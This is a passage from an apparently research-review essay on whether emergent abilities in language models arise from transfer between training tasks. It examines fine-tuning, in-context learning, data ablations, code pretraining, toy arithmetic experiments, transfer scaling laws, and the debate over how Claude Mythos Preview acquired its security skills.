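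Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differ only in their training text. When they compared models with the same loss on a common set of web pages, the second version rose above chance earlier on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The training text therefore affected these abilities beyond its effect on general prediction. The comparison doesn't show why. The newer text may have contained more exam questions, or more material on the subjects themselves.

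### Does fine-tuning supply the ability or release it?

Fine-tuning can help in two ways. It can teach a model something new, or teach it to use something it had already learned in the main training. If it only does the second, the knowledge may well have come from other tasks, and the disappearing threshold is not evidence against transfer. These experiments therefore don't show that emergent abilities are simply a matter of practice. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out abilities that were already there.

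For MMLU, the evidence favours the view that fine-tuning released existing knowledge rather than adding it. Older models matched newer ones in the cloze format before any fine-tuning, so they already had comparable knowledge. The practice material was only about 30 million tokens, compared with at least 300 billion in each model's main training. Snell and colleagues could often detect a threshold after fine-tuning on only a few hundred examples, which is far too few to teach the contents of a broad set of exams.

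The GSM8K results are harder to interpret. The models practiced on 200 million tokens of mathematics, enough to teach them some of it, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had no equivalent of the cloze format to test what the models knew beforehand. The practice may have both taught the models new mathematics and helped them use what they already knew.

Four further observations would help to separate them:

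- **Change the content and keep the format.** Fine-tune one copy of the model on relevant problems and another on problems with the same layout from unrelated subjects. If both improve equally, the practice taught the format and released the rest. If only the relevant problems help, the practice supplied content.
- **Vary the amount.** A steep gain from a few hundred examples, followed by a plateau, points to release. Gains that continue with each new type of problem point to supply. This evidence is weak on its own, because a model might also learn a simple skill from a few hundred examples.
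- **Start from nothing.** Give the same practice to an untrained network of the same design. If it does as well as the trained model, the practice was sufficient. If it fails, the main training contributed something.
- **Remove the suspected source.** Train two copies of a model, one without the source task, and then give both the same practice. If the copy without it stays behind, the source provided something that this practice could not replace.

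The last of these is the most informative because it tests a specific source rather than the main training as a whole, but it also requires the most resources. If the two copies perform equally well, the result is ambiguous, since the practice may have replaced knowledge that the source had supplied.

After all the models were fine-tuned on the same task examples, scores still rose steeply with the computation used to train each model, in almost a straight line. Differences in practice explain why newer models beat older ones at the same scale, but not why larger models score higher after the same practice. The larger models may have brought more knowledge from other tasks, or they may have been better at learning from the examples.

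### Examples in the prompt

Solved examples in the prompt can also draw out an ability. A model's use of these examples is called in-context learning. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) ran more than 1,000 experiments and concluded that supposed emergent abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language.

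*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a study of four model families on 22 tasks. To separate influences that earlier tests had mixed together, the researchers tested the models with and without solved examples and examined the effect of fine-tuning on instructions separately. They also used a scoring method that accepts correct answers in different words. Without examples, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions, neither of which requires much reasoning, were Hindu Knowledge, which mostly tests memory for facts, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests formal knowledge of language.

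Berti and colleagues question whether the findings still apply, because much stronger models have since appeared, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 96.4% on GSM8K. This is a fair warning against using results from GPT-3 and Llama to set limits on current systems. But a high score doesn't show where an ability came from, and developers had given these models a great deal of additional training. To overturn the conclusion, someone would have to repeat the controls on the newer models.

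A handful of solved examples can show a model which task to perform, but they can hardly teach it arithmetic or a foreign language, so most of what it uses must already be in its parameters. In-context learning therefore describes how examples elicit an ability, but doesn't explain how the model acquired it. The model may have acquired it through transfer during the main training or through direct practice on the task.

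Three of the same researchers, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), later compared the two ways of drawing out an ability in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They fine-tuned 90 models on instructions, starting from versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They then compared each fine-tuned model, given no solved examples, with its base model, which was given some. The tests included three tasks that earlier researchers had classed as emergent and three that they had not.

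The fine-tuned model tended to do well without examples on the tasks where the base model did well with them. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the main training data limit what both models can do, and that the instruction data have some added influence. This is only moderate evidence that fine-tuning releases abilities the base model already had rather than supplying new ones. The two models' results would also correlate if some tasks were simply harder for both. The developers had not published the main training data, so nobody could link the limits to particular texts.

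Bigoulaeva and colleagues also mention evidence against broad transfer from earlier researchers, who found that instruction-tuned models did poorly at addition in base 9. This follows the same logic as ordinary addition but uses a different set of digits, so a model that had learned addition as a general procedure should have done better. The apparently broad ability may have been tied more closely to the forms the model was trained on most. An investigator can test for this by changing a convention that the supposed skill doesn't depend on, such as the number base.

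### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard these checks are to apply to a commercial model. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and turning them into working attacks (exploits). In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's own account of its tests, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is a claim of transfer, with programming as one source task and exploiting flaws as the target.

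The improvement was large. In an Anthropic test that used flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Another test graded results on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the two lowest levels well over a hundred times, so it already had part of the skill, but only Mythos Preview reached the highest level, on ten programs. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a step up over earlier models, in a field where performance was already improving fast.

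Others have repeated Anthropic's claim in a stronger form. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks. Carlini and colleagues had said only that they did not *explicitly* train it to have these capabilities. That could be true even if the training included security material, as long as nobody included it to produce those capabilities.

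A rival conjecture is that Anthropic trained the model directly on security tasks using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Security tasks suit this method because a computer can often check whether an attempt worked. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on one class of flaws partly because standard tools can confirm them automatically. They also describe the model as strong in every area but strikingly capable in security, and targeted practice would tend to produce such an uneven profile. This evidence is not decisive, because exploiting flaws depends heavily on programming and might improve more than other skills when a model gets better at writing code.

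Another commentator, uberdavid, in *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, attributes the model's security skills to an exceptional amount of reinforcement learning on code in general. That would fit Anthropic's account, because the skills would have come from other programming tasks. But uberdavid calls the post informed speculation and notes that Anthropic has not confirmed how it trained the model. The conjecture about direct training is no better supported.

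Anthropic's tests deal well with contamination. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview look for flaws that nobody had yet discovered, so it could not have read about them in training. This precaution was justified, because on some known flaws the model had referred to published explanations of how to exploit them. A later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), used 12 cases that became known after the latest knowledge cutoff of any model tested, and Mythos Preview succeeded on all of them. But a model could pass both tests after practising on thousands of older cases.

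To go further, outsiders would need to know which tasks Anthropic used in reinforcement learning, how many involved security, and what the company means by "explicitly". The definition matters because exercises in repairing security flaws are a source task if the target is writing exploits, but direct training if the target is security work in general. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

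The main training text raises a similar problem. It must have contained a lot about security, since the model could refer to published explanations, and Carlini and colleagues credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise. But people outside the company can't see the text, so they can't estimate how much of the skill comes from training on text about exploits and how much from learning to program.

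Outsiders can't apply the equal-practice test either. They would have to fine-tune both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same security tasks and see whether the gap closed, but Anthropic hasn't released either model's parameters. Even if the gap closed, they still wouldn't know whether fine-tuning had taught Opus 4.6 the skill or brought out one it already had.

Anthropic is in a better position to check this. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the same model has sections on evaluating training environments and monitoring training data, so the company evidently examines both. It could publish the share of reinforcement learning tasks that involved security and the rule it used to decide what counted as explicit training. That would largely settle whether the model practised the task directly. To show that the skill came from programming, Anthropic would have to train a version of the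 model on much less code and see how much of the skill disappeared.

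## Adding and removing other tasks in the training data

Larger models still scored higher after every model had received the same practice, and knowledge from other tasks is one possible reason. A data ablation tests this directly by comparing versions of the same model trained with and without one kind of data. However, removing data changes several things at once, and studies disagree about transfer partly because they held different things fixed.

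### What to hold fixed

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 billion tokens, 20 billion of them program code, and wants to know whether the code helped with arithmetic. If she trains a second model without the code, it gets a fifth fewer tokens and may do worse for that reason alone. If she replaces the code with other text, both models train on the same number of tokens, but the result depends on what that text contains. If it contains many sums, the second model gets extra direct practice at arithmetic and may score higher than the first even if code is useful.

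Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, dealt with this by using two designs. In the competitive design, the total stays at 132 billion tokens and code displaces English text. In the additive design, the English text stays at 132 billion tokens and the code comes on top. If code makes up a fraction m of the mixture, the total is then

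N_total = N_lang / (1 − m)

A mixture that is half code therefore has 264 billion tokens. Extra training might help regardless of what the added data contains, so the researchers also trained models on the same larger totals of English alone. If the model trained with code beats the one trained on 132 billion tokens of English but not the one trained on 264 billion, more English would have done just as well.

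A full ablation has six steps:

1. Define the source task and the target task, and check that the version "without" the source really lacks it.
2. Give every version the same target-task material in the same amount.
3. Match the total number of tokens, using neutral text as filler. For models of the same size and design, this also roughly matches the computation.
4. Train another version on a control task, which resembles the source task in length and format but lacks the knowledge that is supposed to transfer.
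5. Train several copies of each version from different starting values.
6. Repeat the comparison at several model sizes.

The effect of adding a task is easy to misjudge when the training data already contains similar material. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), researchers trained models of 2.8 and 4.2 billion parameters on web text partly replaced with Python code. With one collection of web text, using up to 50% Python did not harm performance on language tasks and greatly improved the models' ability to track changing situations in short stories. With another collection, the gains were less clear, probably because it already contained code. An investigator who used only the second collection might have concluded that code had little effect.

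### A worked example: learning to add

*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) reports such comparisons on networks small enough to train in large numbers. The networks solved nested calculations such as max(3, min(7, 4, 9)), which equals 4, and wrote out the intermediate steps. Some operations pick the largest, smallest or middle number. Others use modular arithmetic, in which counting restarts from zero at a fixed number called the modulus, so 7 + 5 makes 2 when the modulus is 10. To stop networks from passing the test by memorizing answers, the researchers kept 100 of the 1,000 possible triplets of digits out of training and put at least one of them in every test question.

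The researchers wanted to find the learning transition, the smallest model size at which a network learns a task. For each mixture of tasks, they trained networks of many sizes, fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy against the number of parameters, and took the transition to be the size at which the curve reached 80% of its final height. They chose 80% over 50% because a network at the 50% point has not reliably mastered the task and may partly be memorising.

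The transition falls where accuracy reaches 80% of the curve's own ceiling. That is 80% accuracy if the curve levels off at 100%, but 48% if it levels off at 60%, so comparing two transitions requires knowing both ceilings. Some of the paper's supplementary graphs use 50% instead of 80%, so the transition sizes they show are not comparable with those in the main graphs.

Trained on one operation at a time, the networks learned maximum and minimum most easily, while addition took about ten times as many parameters. Training on a second task changed the size they needed, but only for some pairs:

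| Target task | Other tasks in training | Size needed, compared with the target task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Multiplication, modulus not prime | 3.6 times smaller on average |
| Addition | Multiplication, prime modulus | No benefit |
| Addition | Alternating addition and subtraction | No benefit |
| Addition | Maximum and median, learned beforehand | Up to 7 times smaller |
| Multiplication, prime modulus | Maximum | 3.3 times smaller on average |
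| Multiplication, prime modulus | Maximum and addition | About 1.3 times larger |

Training on finding the largest number helped a great deal with addition, though that task involves no adding. Alternating addition and subtraction, as in 7 − 4 + 9, gave no benefit despite using almost the same procedure as addition. Someone who picks a source task because it resembles the target may therefore test the wrong one.

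Joint training might have helped only by supplying more examples. To check this, Both and colleagues trained networks on calculations with three numbers. Networks trained on 900 additions alone reached about 50% accuracy when training stopped as soon as progress stalled. When the training data also included 1,800 maximum and median calculations, accuracy reached 100%. The researchers also tested a mixture with the total kept at 900, using 300 examples of each operation. Networks trained on this mixture got half of the new additions right and were ten times smaller than the addition-only networks, which eventually reached about 80%. The factor of ten overstates the saving in size because the smaller networks were less accurate, but they had also seen only a third as many additions.

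The most informative control was an addition table with its answers randomly reassigned, keeping only the rule that a + b equals b + a. This scrambled table was nearly as hard as real addition for networks trained on it alone, which suggests that networks trained only on real addition were also largely memorising it. Adding maximum and median to the training made the scrambled table harder to learn, although the same tasks had made real addition much easier. The mixed networks' accuracy on the scrambled table is given as 60% in the main text but about 20% in a graph. This discrepancy matters little for the conclusion, which rests on the tasks having opposite effects on the two tables. Extra training or familiarity with the format would have helped with both, so the benefit to real addition must have depended on the relations between numbers.

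#### What the networks learned about numbers

A network stores each number as a list of values, called an embedding, which training adjusts. Both and colleagues measured how similar the embeddings of every pair of numbers were, averaged the results over successful networks, and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the numbers differed. Networks trained on multiplication separated odd from even numbers and put the numbers roughly in order. Networks trained on multiplication and addition together kept this arrangement, but those trained on addition alone had only a weak one. Networks trained on alternating addition and subtraction had a clear but different arrangement. Training on that task together with addition destroyed the structure each had produced alone, which would explain why the pairing failed.

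Knowing whether numbers are odd or even helps with addition because two even numbers, or two odd ones, always have an even sum, while an even and an odd number have an odd sum. With a modulus of 20, this rules out half the possible answers. With a modulus of 43 the rule fails, since 42 + 3 is 45, which wraps round to 2, an even number. Multiplication also has fewer patterns to learn when the modulus is prime. As expected from this explanation, the embeddings grouped numbers by their remainders on division by 3 and 5 when the modulus was 45, but showed no strong grouping when it was 43.

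The timing also fits knowledge transfer. In joint training, the networks learned maximum first, then median, and the embeddings became organised before accuracy on addition rose. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on addition and multiplication, then gradually withdrew the multiplication. These networks finished with over 95% accuracy on addition, compared with about 15% for networks of the same size trained only on addition. Other networks learned maximum and median before training on addition. They forgot the earlier tasks but kept the organised embeddings.

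Both and colleagues call this causal evidence, and it shows that the earlier training caused the improvement. It is weaker evidence that the embeddings were responsible, because the earlier training also changed the rest of the network. A stricter test would be to copy only the embeddings into a fresh network and check whether it learns addition as easily.

They also tried tasks without numbers, in which networks combined rearrangements of six objects. According to the main text, training on rearranging three at a time reduced the network size needed by a factor of 5 to 6. But in a supplementary caption, networks needed 1,100 parameters to exceed 90% accuracy with the easier tasks and 1,900 without them, a reduction by a factor of less than 2. The easier tasks reduced the size needed in both accounts, but the amount is uncertain.

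#### Why the model size matters

In these experiments, transfer changed how large a network had to be to learn a task. For example, a network might need 100,000 parameters to learn addition alone, but only 30,000 with a helpful source task. Removing the source task would then eliminate nearly the whole ability at 50,000 parameters. It would make no difference at 10,000, where the network fails either way, or at 200,000, where it succeeds either way.

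A single comparison can therefore miss transfer entirely. The effect is also the opposite of what would explain emergence, because the source task let *smaller* networks succeed and large ones didn't need it. The experiments by Both and colleagues show that other tasks can determine where a threshold lies, but not that larger models are better at transferring knowledge between tasks. They also cover only tiny networks and artificial tasks.

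### Borrowing the ability to handle longer inputs

A network that learns to add numbers of up to 16 digits usually fails on longer ones. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on a related task with longer numbers could help. They trained small networks on addition of up to 16 digits and, at the same time, on related tasks of up to 32 digits. These included subtraction and a pair of tasks that split addition into two parts, adding each column without carrying and marking where carries occur.

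Networks trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits. Many of the jointly trained networks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, although their training included no additions of that length. The same thing happened with text manipulation and mazes. Networks trained to reverse long strings and, as a separate task, to swap capital and small letters in them could then do both operations together on longer strings than those used to train the combined task. In mazes, training on finding the shortest path helped with tracing a search that backtracks from dead ends, and vice versa.

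Cai and colleagues tested whether the related tasks helped only because their longer inputs got the networks used to length. A control task that looked exactly like long addition but only required copying the first number gave no benefit. The benefit shrank when they used only one half of the split addition task, and the half that added column by column was more useful than the half that marked carries. Transfer was strongest when the two training lengths were within a factor of two of each other.

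The effect was unreliable, however. Each experiment trained five copies of the network that differed only in their starting values, and some did not generalize to longer inputs at all. Accuracy on additions of 17 to 32 digits also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the researchers stopped training. Removing the component that encodes each token's position in the input weakened the transfer in most tasks. The same ablation may therefore have different results on different network designs.

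Cai and colleagues repeated several of the comparisons on SmolLM, a language model with 360 million parameters, and got similar results. They also fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in its original training. Later checkpoints did better on additions and mazes longer than those in the fine-tuning data, even though the model had scored almost zero on the addition task before fine-tuning. The researchers credit training on natural language, but SmolLM's training data also contained program code, and the later checkpoints had simply had more training of every kind. The source of the improvement remains unknown without a version trained on only one kind of text.

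### Help without any shared knowledge

Earlier training can speed up later learning even when there is nothing to carry over. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) trained a small image-recognition network on photographs with random labels. A picture of a frog might be labelled as a truck, so the network could only memorise the labels. The researchers then switched to a new set of random labels and measured how long the network took to learn them.

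After a warm-up of about five epochs (complete passes through the training data), each further epoch on the old labels saved about one epoch on the new ones. The saving was roughly the same when the two tasks used different photographs. In another version, the network first trained on images of random coloured dots. For a time, this was even more efficient than first training on the photographs, although random dots contain no information about photographs.

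Yu and Guth looked for the cause by resetting parts of the trained network to their starting values. The weights in the last layer had grown to almost 24 times their original overall size, and larger weights produce larger adjustments at each training step. When they scaled these weights back down, the last layer's benefit disappeared. The earlier layers had hardly grown, and their benefit remained after rescaling. Part of that benefit came from how their weights varied together, and the rest is unexplained.

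When the researchers drew new labels for the same photographs after each epoch of earlier training, the network later learned more slowly than one with no earlier training. A control task can therefore distort a comparison by slowing later learning as well as by speeding it up.

These results concern how quickly small image networks memorise labels, and any of these networks would have memorised them eventually. But language models usually train for a fixed number of steps. If a source task only speeds up learning, a model trained with it may succeed before training ends while a model trained without it fails, and the difference will look like knowledge transferred from the source task.

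This matters most in experiments that train on the source before the target. The fair baseline there is a network that has trained just as long on something else, rather than an untrained one. It also helps to check whether the benefit survives when the weights are scaled back to their original size, and whether the network trained without the source catches up with more training. The scrambled table in Both and colleagues' experiment is some evidence against a general speed-up, because a network that simply learned faster should have learned the scrambled sums faster too.

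### Whether program code teaches reasoning

The best-studied claim of transfer in full language models is that training on program code improves reasoning in general. This is plausible because code is orderly, breaks problems into steps and refers back to things defined much earlier. Developers have acted on the claim by raising the share of code in their training data. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) note that code made up 4.5% of the training data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3.

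Some of the early evidence was unsound. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on text and code, outperformed text-only models with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters on reasoning tests. Petty and colleagues point out that the model trained on code was given about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models about 26.5 billion, and that the networks and training settings also differed slightly. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of code from the effect of extra training.

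Aryabumi and colleagues trained models with 470 million parameters on 400 billion tokens each, using a text-only model as the baseline. One model trained on code for the first half and on text with a little code for the second half. It scored 8.8% higher than the baseline on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language. A model that started with an equal mixture of text and code scored 8.2% higher, and one that kept that mixture throughout scored only 3.2% higher. These percentages are relative, so a gain of 8.2% turns a score of 50 into about 54. Because the baseline trained for just as long, the speed-up that Yu and Guth found is a less likely explanation for these gains.

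The training recipe affected factual knowledge more. The model that began with an equal mixture of code and text beat the baseline by about 4%, and beat the one that began with code alone by 21%. At 2.8 billion parameters, the models that finished training on text again beat the one that had code in its training data throughout on language tasks. This comparison does not show whether the benefit of adding code, compared with training on text alone, grows with model size.

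The order of training also mattered in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A model trained on code and then mathematics scored 21.9% on the GSM8K word problems, compared with 20.5% for one trained on mathematics alone. Mixing the same code and mathematics in a single stage lowered the score to 17.6%. The code-first model trained on 400 billion more tokens than the mathematics-only model, so its small lead could reflect extra training. But extra training cannot explain why the mixture did worse than mathematics alone, which is a case of negative transfer, at least for problems solved without running a program.

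#### Gains on some tasks, losses on others

Petty and colleagues measured the effect of code in the training data across a wide range of tasks, using models with 374 million parameters and five sets of starting values for each mixture. Code helped the models turn sentences into logical expressions. On one of the harder versions of this task, the fitted line rose by about 15 percentage points between no code and all code. To see whether the answers had improved only in form, the researchers checked whether their brackets balanced. Code hardly changed that, which suggests that it had improved the content of the answers.

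Arithmetic also improved, especially with longer numbers. When the total amount of data was fixed, the benefit peaked with code at 40% to 50% of the data and declined beyond that. Performance on other tasks got worse, including converting active sentences to passive ones, finding the shared meaning of word parts, and answering general-knowledge questions.

Code may cause losses like these by displacing text that the model needed, or by interfering with learning even when the model sees just as much text. The additive design separates these two causes, and some of the losses remained under it, so displacement does not explain all of them. On the active-to-passive task, models with code also did worse than models given the same total amount of English. Petty and colleagues suspect that a smaller share of English weakens a model's grasp of linguistic structure, but they did not test this.

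To see whether code helped overall, they fitted a line for each BIG-bench task of performance against the share of code. They then shuffled the shares within each task to see what lines chance would produce. In the competitive multiple-choice test, the real slopes varied more than the shuffled ones, and the quarter of tasks that code helped most gained more than chance would explain, but the average slope did not differ significantly from the shuffled average. This test supports the claim that code helps some tasks strongly and harms others, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's discussion that code is helpful on balance.

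*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from many existing models and estimated that reasoning in natural language is best when code makes up 15% to 25% of the training data. Because the models also differ in many other ways, this estimate can suggest which mixtures to test, but it doesn't measure transfer.

#### Separating code from the text around it

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) dispute that code helps reasoning at all. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, which reports the newest large experiment, they argue that earlier researchers defined code too broadly. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, counted web formats such as HTML and Markdown, which contain a lot of ordinary text. Zhao, Fang and colleagues separated standalone programs from documents that combine code with explanations, such as worked solutions in science or finance. They then removed only the standalone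 programs from a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and kept the total number of training tokens fixed.

The model trained with the programs was far better at programming, but its mathematics scores were 14.38% lower on average. Scores on the school-level GSM8K problems hardly changed, while scores fell by 22.64% on the harder MATH benchmark and by 47.16% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. These figures appear to be relative changes, which can make a small drop from a low score look large.

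The design has a serious weakness as a test of transfer. When the researchers removed the code, they filled the space by increasing every other kind of data in proportion, including mathematics. If a corpus is 20% code and 10% mathematics, removing the code this way raises mathematics to 12.5%, so the model without code trains on a quarter more mathematics. The researchers acknowledge that code takes up budget that could have gone to mathematics, which is a real drawback for a developer with a fixed budget. But the comparison does not show that code interferes with mathematical reasoning, because the amount of mathematics changed as well.

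The supplementary results are also less striking. The researchers repeated the experiment on four other models, including conventional ones with 1 and 5 billion parameters. The versions trained without code scored only about 1 to 2 percentage points higher on average across the mathematics benchmarks listed for each model. On OlympiadBench, all four models did better with code, the opposite of the main result. The paper gives only single scores and doesn't report how much they vary across repeated runs, so some of these differences may be luck.

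Removing the mathematics data also had mixed effects. In the main experiment, mathematics data raised scores on competitive programming problems by 37.11% but lowered scores by 17.30% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does. Mathematics data raised the CruxEval score in all four of the other models, so the paper's further tests did not support the claim that mathematics harms this skill.

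Zhao, Fang and colleagues think that visible step-by-step structure is what helps, whether or not the text contains a program. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from ordinary web text, then used it to find documents in their mathematics data that it classified as code. Giving these documents a larger share of the mathematics budget raised mathematics scores by 17.56% on average, though the GSM8K score fell by 6.29%. This supports their view that structure matters, but using better mathematics documents to improve mathematics is direct training rather than transfer. The researchers also never removed the documents that mix code with explanations, so their proposal that those documents produced the gains in earlier studies remains untested.

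Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, studied the same question by altering the training code. They fine-tuned models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 120,000 programming exercises or the same number of exercises in ordinary language. Training on code, or on an equal mixture of the two, generally gave the best or competitive results. They then altered the code, for example by removing all spaces, replacing variable names with meaningless ones, swapping keywords for nonsense words or adding false comments.

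Damaging the code's structure hurt performance more than damaging its meaning, especially on mathematics and programming tests. Pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code, and even code with misleading content remained competitive if its surface patterns survived. By contrast, scrambling the addition table in Both and colleagues' experiment destroyed the relations between numbers and removed the benefit. If scrambled code helps nearly as much as real code, the benefit probably doesn't come from knowing what programs do. But all these models had completed their main training before the experiment and may already have learned from code during that training, so the results show the effect of adding a little more code, not how much code contributed originally.

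### Training on mathematics and on instructions

Many developers now use reinforcement learning on mathematics to improve their models' reasoning. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that in most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other fields. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning improved the model in other fields too, while fine-tuning on written solutions often reduced its general abilities. The starting model and subject were the same, so the difference in transfer came from the training method.

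The benefit of training on other tasks also depends on which task is being tested. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used 92,000 problems from six fields. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved readily when the model was trained on other fields, but performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved substantially only with training on those same kinds of problems. The researchers connect this to the main training, which contains plenty of material on the first three subjects and little on the others. If so, training in another field mostly helps a model use what it already knows, and these experiments do not identify the earlier source of that knowledge.

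Instruction tuning is the clearest case in which the benefit of training on other tasks depends on model size. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a Google model on dozens of tasks phrased as instructions and called the result FLAN. They tested it on types of task left out of the fine-tuning and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved performance on these unfamiliar tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it at 8 billion and below.

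Here, unlike in the addition experiments, transfer could explain an emergent ability, because the same source data harmed small models and helped large ones. It is less clear what transferred, but models fine-tuned on the same tasks without the written instructions did much worse on new tasks, so the large models had probably learned to follow instructions rather than gained knowledge of the subjects. The researchers suggest that the training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. If so, the larger models benefited because they had room to learn the source tasks without losing what they already knew.

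## Measuring how transfer changes with model size

Transfer can explain why an ability appears only in larger models if it helps those models more than smaller ones. Instruction tuning helped larger models more, but the source tasks for addition did not. Researchers therefore have to measure the same transfer at several model sizes to see whether the benefit grows.

### Counting transfer in units of data

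Test scores are an awkward unit for measuring transfer, because a five-point gain means something different for a model that is guessing than for one that already gets 90% right. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) instead measures transfer from English text to the programming language Python as an amount of data. This amount, called the effective data transferred, is the extra Python that a model trained only on Python would have needed to match the loss of a model of the same size that had trained on English first.

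Measuring it takes four steps:

1. Choose a model size and train copies from scratch on different amounts of Python. This gives a curve of loss against the amount of Python.
2. Train another model of that size on English, then fine-tune it on a small amount of Python.
3. Find the point on the curve where a model trained from scratch has the same loss, and subtract the Python used in fine-tuning.
4. Repeat with other model sizes and other amounts of Python.

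If a model fine-tuned on 1 million characters of Python matched one trained from scratch on 50 million, the English text would have been worth 49 million characters. Hernandez and colleagues repeated the measurement over four orders of magnitude in model size and found that a simple formula fitted the results:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The exponent α sets how fast transfer grows with the amount of Python, β sets how fast it grows with model size, and k is a constant that sets the overall level. The researchers fitted these values for two kinds of earlier training:

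| Training before Python | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other programming languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

With β at 0.38, a model with ten times as many parameters transfers about 2.4 times as much (10^0.38). Doubling transfer takes about six times as many parameters.

For a model with 40 million parameters that trains on English and then on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

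19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 140 million characters

That is about 475 times as much Python as the model was given. The paper's graph of this case shows roughly 1,000 times, so the formula can be off by a factor of two for a single model. The advantage shrinks as the amount of real Python grows. With 30 million characters instead of 300,000, the formula gives a multiple of only about 11, if it still holds at that amount. Transfer should therefore matter most for targets that are rare in the training data.

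The comparison with models trained from scratch is the most relevant one for emergence. With a small, fixed amount of Python data, models trained only on Python soon stopped improving as they got larger, while those trained on English first continued to improve. Skipping the English training therefore hurts large models more than small ones, as expected if transfer explains why larger models do better.

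One other possible explanation is that the English text contained some Python, so the models learned it directly rather than through transfer. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models performed as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to about 0.3% of the text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much Python to the text. If stray Python had been responsible, this should have doubled the effective amount of Python, but it increased by a factor of 4.5. They concluded that most of the effect was real transfer. The check is indirect because they never measured how much Python the text contained.

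The second is that any long training might have helped, whatever its content, as in Yu and Guth's experiments with random labels. The researchers trained every model until it stopped improving, so a head start alone is unlikely to explain the result. They had no control model trained on irrelevant material, but the second row of the table partly makes up for this. In the worked case, replacing half the text with code in other programming languages raises the transferred data from about 140 million characters to about 550 million, so the content of the earlier training mattered.

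β was the same in both rows. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that it depends on the network's design and the target, not on the source. If that were generally true, researchers could measure β with one source and use it for others. But the evidence covers only one target and two sources, both containing English, which is too little to rely on.

### How smooth transfer can look like a threshold

In the formula, transfer has no threshold, but an ability that depends on it may have one. Suppose that a programming task needs the equivalent of 1 billion characters of Python, that a model fails completely with less, and that this requirement is the same at every size. All the models train on English and then on 300,000 characters of Python:

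| Parameters | Effective data transferred (characters) | Result on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 60 million | Fails |
| 40 million | 140 million | Fails |
| 400 million | 340 million | Fails |
| 4 billion | 820 million | Fails |
| 40 billion | 2 billion | Succeeds |

The model with 40 million parameters has about a seventh of the transfer it needs. Because transfer grows slowly with model size, reaching the required amount would take about 170 times as many parameters, or 6.8 billion. Tests of these five models would show four failures over a thousandfold range of sizes and then a success, although each model transferred 2.4 times as much as the one before.

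This calculation is an illustration, and its main assumption is probably too simple. Larger models may need less data to reach the same level, which would make the threshold come earlier. The last two rows also go beyond the experiment, whose largest models were about a hundredth the size of GPT-3. But the calculation shows how transfer from other tasks could still produce a sudden jump if the ability needs a fixed amount of knowledge and the test gives no credit for partial knowledge.

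The loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found are consistent with this explanation. To show that transfer caused one of them, a researcher would have to remove the source of the transferred knowledge and see whether the threshold moved to a larger model size or disappeared from the range tested.

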